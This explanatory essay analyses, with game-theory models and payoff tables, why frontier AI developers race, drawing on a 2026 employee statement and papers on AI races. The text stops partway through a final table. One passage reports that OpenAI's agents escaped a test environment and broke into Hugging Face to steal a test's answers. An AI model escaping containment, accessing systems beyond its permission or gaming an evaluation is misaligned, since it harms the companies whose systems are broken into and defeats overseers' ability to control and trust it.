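# Why AI developers race instead of cooperating: short time horizons, concentrated power and game theory

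## What cooperation between AI developers would involve

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples in 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Many of their leaders and employees say they would prefer to develop AI more slowly or jointly with their rivals, but each company keeps racing. Proposed explanations draw on game theory, research on how companies and investors weigh the near future against the far future, and worries about the power advanced AI could give to whoever controls it.

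On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. It soon had 1,171 signatures. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that the tools to slow the field don't exist and each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...".

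This is a request for preparation, and the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but would like the option of one later. Some signatories want more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the drafters of "softpedaling" the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted Soares at length but defended the mild wording because it let people sign who disagree about how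 large the danger is and whether the time to act has come. Because the wording accommodates such different views, it is hard to tell from the signatures how much slower the signatories would like to go.

The signatures are better evidence of who is worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Only a small minority of ordinary staff did. A tally that thezvi reproduced put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4% across the three. These percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to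 *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. In thezvi's view, the one conspicuous absence was xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

A security breach made the statement urgent. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had declared that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies were delaying some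 releases or giving selected partners access first, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September Amodei and Altman were among the leaders who agreed that development needs to slow down.

OpenAI's pause complicates the signatories' claim a little, since the company slowed down alone, without a rule that binds its rivals. But the pause was partial, and it may have benefited OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without it even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. A company can slow down alone when doing so serves its own interest, but this is harder when a slowdown would be good for everyone and hurt the company that goes first.

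AI developers are in a race only if reaching a goal before their rivals brings a reward and going faster leaves fewer resources for safety. Two companies that compete to answer customers' questions more cheaply, without having to skimp on testing, are in ordinary competition, and outsiders have little reason to want them slowed. The goal of a race can vary. *Pacing the Frontier* raises concerns about AI that automates AI research, a milestone that could come before AGI. It proposes pacing the whole field, which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. This would require a limit that binds every developer in the race at once.

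### Four degrees of cooperation

Rival AI developers would cooperate by agreeing to share findings, follow common rules, limit their pace or merge their work. Some of these agreements require a developer to give up much more than others, so a company that refuses one may accept another.

**Sharing safety findings** costs least. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the developers founded in 2023, runs the main existing scheme. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

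- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards);
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols while protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law, but it gave no figures for how much they had shared. A participating firm gives up some staff time and the secrecy of its own weaknesses. Reporting a dangerous capability may also hint to rivals how far its unreleased models have come. The firm keeps its training methods, release dates and customers. Even so, firms hesitate, and in a May 2026 issue brief the Frontier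 Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage them to share.

**Common safety standards** go further, because they limit what a company may do with its own product. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to press reports summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents,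 and would certify outside auditors.

A member of such a body would pay for the tests, give auditors access, publish or at least report its failures, and lose some control over when it releases models. How much control it loses would depend on the penalty for ignoring the rules, and the planners have not set out any enforcement powers. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies continued without the government, hoping to launch by early 2027.

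**Limits on pace** would restrict what the companies compete on. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, Axios reported. Days later Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Amodei has since made his own pacing proposals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, so a limit need not be a fixed number of months.

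Under either version, a participant gives up capabilities it could have had by a certain date, the revenue from them, and possibly its lead. Experts told Nolan that developers want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Each company would also have to give up privacy, because someone would need to inspect research that never reaches the public as a product.

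**A merged or joint project** requires developers to give up the most. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise of this type. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A company that kept this promise would hand over its research staff and computing power, and give up its say over how and when to use the result, as well as its chance of being first. Its investors would also need to accept this.

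The order is rough, because a safety standard strict enough to block a company's main model for a year would hurt it more than a pace limit that applied only in an emergency. The arrangements differ more reliably in how much each depends on the other companies' good faith. A warning about a jailbreak helps the company that receives it even if that company never returns the favour, and the sender loses little. But a company that slows down while its rivals secretly speed up bears the full burden of slowing down and gets nothing in return.

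### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. A game has players, strategies each player can choose from, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about. For an AI company, it could reflect profit, reputation and the fear of causing a disaster.

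In a simple example, two fishing boats, North and South, share a bay. Each can set one or two nets for the season. If they set two nets in total, each net catches 10 tonnes of fish. With three nets, each catches 6 tonnes, and with four, each catches 4 tonnes, because heavier fishing leaves fewer fish to breed. Each cell of the table lists North's catch first and South's second.

| | South sets one net | South sets two nets |
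|---|---|---|
| **North sets one net** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **North sets two nets** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If South sets one net, North catches 10 tonnes with one net and 12 with two. If South sets two nets, North catches 6 tonnes with one and 8 with two. North catches more with two nets in both cases, so setting two is a dominant strategy, meaning one that gives a player its best payoff whatever the others do. The same is true for South, whose payoffs are symmetrical. Both therefore set two nets and catch 8 tonnes each, although they would have caught 10 each if both had set one.

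That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If one boat took in its second net while the other kept fishing with two, its catch would fall from 8 tonnes to 6. Both boats would do better with one net each, but that is not an equilibrium, since either could raise its catch from 10 tonnes to 12 by adding a net. Self-interest alone would therefore not keep the captains to a promise to set one net each. This pattern is called a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI developers in July 2026. The fishing example does not show whether the developers' payoffs have this shape.

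A harbour master could change the outcome by fining any boat 3 tonnes for using a second net. Against a rival with one net, a second net would then yield 9 tonnes instead of 12, which is worse than the 10 from using one net. Against a rival with two nets, it would yield 5 instead of 8, which is worse than 6. One net becomes the dominant strategy, so both boats catch 10 tonnes and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 2 tonnes has the same effect. The rule changes the captains' payoffs without making them less selfish, but it only works if the harbour master can count the nets. The "technical and governance tools" in the employees' statement would make the equivalent checks possible for AI development, and the signatories complain that nobody has built them.

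Many games have no dominant strategy, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and therefore on what it thinks they expect of it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason of this sort for signing the statement, which he said helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can decide the outcome of games without a dominant strategy, but it would change nothing in the fishing table, where a second net is the better choice whatever the other captain believes.

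### Three families of obstacle

AI developers differ from the captains in the boat example, who choose once, at the same time, and both know the numbers. Developers choose repeatedly, can partly observe one another, and disagree about the numbers, especially how likely a catastrophe is. Three kinds of obstacles make it hard for them to cooperate.

AI developers may race instead of cooperating for three kinds of reasons. The first is the payoffs of the race, which depend on how large the reward is for arriving first, how much danger speed adds, and how much of that danger falls on people other than the company that creates it. The second is short time horizons. Restraint costs money this year and prevents harm later, so a company that has to satisfy investors soon may give the later harm little weight. The third is concentrated power. If the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, each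 developer has more reason to want to win and more reason to fear a rival winning.

"Concentration" has two meanings in this debate. Market concentration is how few companies hold most of a market. Power concentration is how few people or bodies can decide how powerful AI is built and used, whether or not a market is involved. An open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, mixes the two. Willison quotes the signatories as arguing that reliance on a few closed models "weakens competition", which is a complaint about the market, and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", which can be a complaint about power as well.

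Market concentration and power concentration can differ. If ten developers of equal size sold competing models, but a single government office decided what each of them could train and for whom, the market would be unconcentrated while power would be highly concentrated. If all the developers instead merged into one project whose board answered to many governments, any of which could block a decision, there would be only one seller, but no single body could decide alone how to use the technology. A merger between rivals raises market concentration by definition, but its effect on power concentration depends on who controls the merged project and who can stop them.

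## When racing is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

The fishing example is a prisoner's dilemma because each captain does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does. AI developers may face the same incentives. But if going faster is dangerous enough, they are instead in a coordination game, which has two stable outcomes, one better for everyone. Each player in such a game cooperates only if it expects the others to. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

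The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, as the harbour master did with a fine, because trust is not enough. In a coordination game, the players already want to cooperate if the others do, so they need assurance, such as inspections that show what the others are doing.

### The boundary between the two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which game applies. They wrote the model at RAND, the American research institute where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Its players are two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The payoffs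 depend on four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which still benefits from adopting the technology.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war.
- x is the chance that a country at baseline is first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.

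If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Two countries at baseline therefore expect (A + B)/2 each. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from accelerating alone:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

(0.5 − x) is the extra chance of being first, and (A − B) is how much better it is to be first than second. If their product is greater than c, a developer gains by accelerating alone.

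Against a rival that accelerates, a country expects (A + B)/2 − c if it accelerates too and xA + (1 − x)B − c if it doesn't. The difference is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive however large c is, since the rival has already created the danger and holding back no longer avoids it. Each country therefore does better by accelerating if the other does, and the type of game depends on whether this is also true when the other holds back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

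Abraham and colleagues don't assign values to these quantities. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side of the test is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the row country's payoff first.

| c = 10 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Accelerate** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

By accelerating, a country gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival also accelerates. The only stable outcome is therefore for both countries to accelerate and get 50 each. Raising the shared cost to 25 changes the game.

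| c = 25 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **Accelerate** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

A country that accelerates alone now gets 51 instead of 60, so neither wants to be the first to speed up. But if both are already accelerating, neither wants to slow down alone, because its payoff would fall from 35 to 19. Mutual acceleration is stable in both tables, so we can't tell which game developers are in just because they are racing. We would learn more from seeing what a developer does once it is sure that its rivals have slowed down.

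With c at 10, a penalty of more than 6 for accelerating would remove the reason to accelerate alone and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A penalty above 16 would make baseline the better choice whatever the rival does. Sharing the prize could also work. If the winner had to give 20 of its 100 to the loser, the gap between A and B would shrink from 80 to 40, and the left side of the test would fall from 16 to 8, below c.

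With c at 25, no penalty is necessary, but each country must be more than 64% confident that the other will hold back, because holding back gains 9 if the rival does the same and loses 16 if it doesn't. The general threshold is 16 divided by c. If c is 100, 16% confidence is enough. If c is 17, just above the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, a country needs to be about 94% confident, so the coordination game is almost as hard to solve as a prisoner's dilemma.

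The outcome also depends on whether one side can visibly move first, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work. If c is 25, a rival that sees a country hold back does best to hold back too, because that yields 60 and accelerating yields 51. If c is 10, the rival does best to accelerate, because that yields 66 instead of 60. A developer that publicly slows down could therefore start a general slowdown when c is 25, but would only lose ground when c is 10.

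### How well the premises fit AI companies

Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a single event that one side reaches first. Writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, object that AI competition has no endpoint, because militaries keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. Many advocates of racing also expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that this may depend on the gap between rivals. A developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case no single step wins the race.

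A long lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Lawfare writers add that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks easily. In RAND's model, easy copying raises B. If B were 60 instead of 20, the left side of the test would fall from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make this a coordination game. If being second were better than being first, each country would prefer the baseline pace whatever the other did.

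These objections are weaker if AI soon takes over much of AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but point out that such rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone, including the leader, to keep control of the AI. Rapid progress would therefore raise both A and c, so it could move the game toward or away from a prisoner's dilemma. If developers instead advance gradually, their earnings along the way also matter, and Abraham and colleagues cover that case with a second model in which developers choose repeatedly.

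The least realistic premise is that countries decide the pace and companies follow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who argues that the race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. The algebra still works with companies as the players, but the prospects for a solution change. Two American companies share a government that could fine them, as the harbour master fined the captains, while two rival countries have no such authority above them. But a company may bear a smaller part of a catastrophe than a country would, so its c may be lower and a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

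There are also more than two companies, and each additional rival makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. Suppose a developer would hold back only if it were at least 64% confident that every rival would too. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 66%, which is just enough. With a fifth, the chance falls to 59% and the developer accelerates, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

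### When players disagree about the danger

Both countries in the model agree about c, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and that disagreement can be enough to cause a race. Suppose two developers face the payoffs from the tables, but Bold Labs believes that c is 10 and Wary Labs believes that it is 25. Bold accelerates whatever Wary does, because it believes the payoffs are those in the first table. Wary would prefer that both hold back, but it knows that Bold won't. By its own estimate, Wary gets 35 from accelerating and 19 from staying behind, so it accelerates too. Both developers, by their own estimates, would have preferred to hold back together, and Wary's greater concern didn't change the outcome.

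Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect this problem to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. They expect even actors who try to behave responsibly to disagree about what is safe. Persuading the most worried developer to worry more would therefore achieve little. In this example, mutual restraint is stable only if the estimate of the least worried developer able to stay in the race rises above 16.

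Merely suspecting disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose both developers privately believe c is 25, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other believes it is 10. Each then gives its rival at most a 60% chance of holding back, which is below the 64% it needs, so both accelerate. If each learned what the other really believed, mutual restraint would become possible. This makes precise John Schulman's hope that the employees' statement would create common knowledge. Believable public statements can help worried developers recognize each other's concern, but they can't change the choice of a developer that really thinks the danger is small.

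The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to solve as the damage accumulates, because the rewards of defecting shrink and everyone can see why. Fishing captains can agree on the danger more easily than AI developers because they can watch their catches decline. A lead in AI doesn't lose value in the same way, and outsiders can't easily see a rival's safety failures. The post concludes that the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma until evidence convinces the racers that they are likely to lose control of what they build. This may overstate the contrast, since everyone could see the warning when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though developers can still disagree about how much worse a more capable system would be.

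### Whether the leaders could simply talk

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that the race is as hard to stop as people assume. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. If the four agreed to pause together, she asks, would they really be unable to win over the other people they need and work out how to verify the pause? She recognises that they would also need China's leader, but wonders whether anyone has seriously tried to talk to him.

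Grace assumes the leaders mean what they say. In the RAND model, if all four believe that c is very large, they are in a coordination game and need only modest confidence in each other to cooperate. A conversation followed by inspections might then be enough. Anyone who disagrees has to explain which part of this description is wrong.

Readers who replied to *An easy coordination problem* on an internet forum offered several explanations. One was that most of these leaders hold power only on certain conditions. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as their companies make progress in AI, and even Musk, who owns more of what he controls, depends on investors who expect growth. Another reader added that companies are partly autonomous and that chief executives control them less than they like to suggest. If so, the payoffs of these four people would not decide the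 outcome of the game.

Others questioned whether the leaders see the payoffs as Grace does. A developer that thinks its own methods will probably make AI safe assigns a small value to c and sees mainly a contest for market share and power. A developer may also overestimate its chance of winning, as governments have often done before wars, or think that the danger depends on who wins. In one reply's example, Anthropic races even though its own superintelligence has a 50% chance of pursuing the wrong goals, because it is almost certain that one built by xAI would do so. The RAND model leaves out this case, because its c is the same whoever wins.

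One reader suggested that a leader might prefer a gamble to a compromise. Two companies could split the world's resources equally, or they could race, with a 49% chance for each of controlling everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. A leader who values all the resources exactly twice as much as half of them would choose the split, because the gamble is worth only 49% of the whole. To prefer the gamble, the leader would have to value all of them slightly more than twice as much as half. That is a small difference in ambition, but the example makes the extreme assumption that racing adds very little danger.

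Events since April have supported part of Grace's argument. By September Altman and Amodei had both agreed that development needs to slow, and OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body with Google, so the leaders are clearly able to talk. But none of this bound any company to a slower pace. It is less clear whether companies need assurance that the others will slow down too, as in a coordination game, or a penalty for those that don't, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

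### How talk of a race can start one

If developers act on what they expect of each other, a false claim that they are racing can become true. Suppose c is 25 and a developer holds back because it is 70% confident that its rival will too. If a campaign about the rival's ambitions lowers that confidence to 60%, accelerating becomes the better choice, and the rival, seeing this, has good reason to accelerate as well. If c were 10, the campaign would change nothing, since both would have accelerated anyway. Talk about a rival's intentions can create a race only in a coordination game, although talk about the size of the prize could turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

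*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, which include an incentive to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the supposed race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's main national plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. The leaders of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but these companies have invested far less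 than their American competitors.

American companies have often used the story of a race with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, on the grounds that the bill would help China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules in exchange for a supposed advantage over a foreign rival.

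A national rule with penalties is the obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma between American developers, but fear of China gives politicians a reason not to adopt one. This may be the most harmful effect that the story of a race with China has on the race between companies. There is strong evidence that companies use the story to oppose such rules, but much less that it has made China speed up. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American government's talk of a race for "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, but they don't claim that this has already happened.

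### The case against racing and the best reply to it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country, and even if many of the racers' assumptions are correct. They start with payoffs that make racing a prisoner's dilemma and revise them step by step. The payoff numbers rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another.

| | Neither races | Races alone | Left behind | Both race |
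|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff for a mutual race falls first, because racing increases several independent dangers. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help a small group seize power, or provoke a rival into a preventive war. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, and a test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. The payoff for racing alone falls next, because the winner might not be able to dominate the others. Finally, the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because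 countries could then verify each other's conduct, work together on safety and reduce the risk of war.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum no longer consider racing the dominant choice, but a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back. The game becomes a true coordination game only when the benefits of cooperation are added. Those benefits depend partly on verification and enforcement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement to cooperate. Their argument shows that cooperation is worth pursuing, but not that a developer should hold back before it has assurance that its rivals will too.

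The best reply from those who favour racing is that a lead can provide time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down later to make superintelligence safe. The country could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country that holds back too early would have no lead to use and no influence over a less careful rival. Advocates of racing can add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may need their help, so an early slowdown would also delay safety research.

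Rendall and colleagues answer that a great deal must go right for the plan to work. The leader would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, persuade or force its rivals to accept its rules, and care enough about safety to use its lead for it. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. The plan also assumes that theft and copying won't erase the lead before the leader wants to use it.

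The two sides disagree most about how a rival would respond. If the rival will race regardless, a developer gets 35 by racing and 19 by holding back, even with c at 25, and Aschenbrenner's advice is sound. If the rival will do whatever the developer does, the developer gets 60 by holding back and 35 by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back and gives it a reason to follow by racing.

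## The prize for arriving first and the risk that all share

The countries in RAND's model either hold back or accelerate. AI developers can choose any speed in between, and two incentives lead each of them to go faster than they would if they chose together. First, a developer that arrives earlier takes customers and influence from its rivals, so it gains even if the industry as a whole doesn't. Second, going faster raises the risk for everyone, but a self-interested developer considers only its own losses.

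### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) proposed an early model of this problem, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

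A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams, that none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is better than losing to an equally safe rival by s × e, so the team gains dse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with a chance of 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous. That costs it d/n. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

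s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely. A higher µ also helps, because skill then matters more than caution in deciding who wins, and a team gains less by cutting corners.

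Knowing more makes the teams less careful. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own skill takes bigger risks the weaker it is, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. If everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but it has to cut safety precautions when the second-best team is nearly as skilled.

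Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much luck the race involves. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because rivals that find out they are far apart compete less.

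Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered the case where the loser's system can cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because its caution no longer determines the whole risk and part of the benefit goes to its rival. Each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's system were dangerous, provided that neither state knows its skill, both contribute equally to the danger, and enmity is 1.

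These models don't show how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from ignoring the danger to others. The only reward for speed in them is beating a rival, so a team that didn't care who won would have no reason to cut safety. Real developers also want to arrive early because money now is worth more to them than money later.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies each force. Gan models a race that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, a more demanding endpoint than AGI. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to use for research that makes AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control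 over AI, which wipes out the value of every developer, no matter which one caused it.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It adds up over the race, so a hazard of 1% a month totals 12% after a year. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because a catastrophe can happen only once.

Delay raises the total hazard because dangerous systems stay in use for longer before the finish, but it also lowers the hazard because safety researchers know more at each step. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds, so delay makes the race safer overall. Gan's "value of a month" is the total hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A developer's "hurdle" is the lowest value at which it accepts another month of delay. The value of a month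 falls as developers slow down, so those with a low hurdle keep slowing down for longer.

If a common rule limited every developer in the race at once, delay would hurt them only by making them all get their money later. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, meaning that developers value a gain 0.25% less for each month they wait for it. They would therefore jointly accept another month of delay if it removed a hazard of at least 0.25%.

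A developer that decides alone demands much more. Suppose that three developers are level, that each will be worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and that one of them will also win a prize worth 3. Each then expects 2, made up of its own 1 and a one-third chance of the prize. These proportions match Gan's baseline, in which the prize is half of the industry's final value. By arriving a month earlier than planned, a developer gains in two ways:

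- It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25% of what it expects.
- Its chance of winning the prize rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds 0.05 to the 2 it expects, or 2.5%.

The developer weighs this 2.75% against the danger it would avoid by waiting. If all three developers waited a month, the hazard would fall by the full value of a month. Each creates a third of the hazard, so one that waits alone removes only a third of that value. Its delay also protects the other two, but it gains nothing from that. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores. The developer accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, so the full value must be at least 8.25%.

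For any number of developers, N, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, which means that a head start of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three developers, the hurdle consists of 0.25% for impatience, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest over the prize. The total, about 8.3%, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

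The table shows how fast developers go in four cases. Two are thought experiments in which Gan removes one force and keeps the other. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
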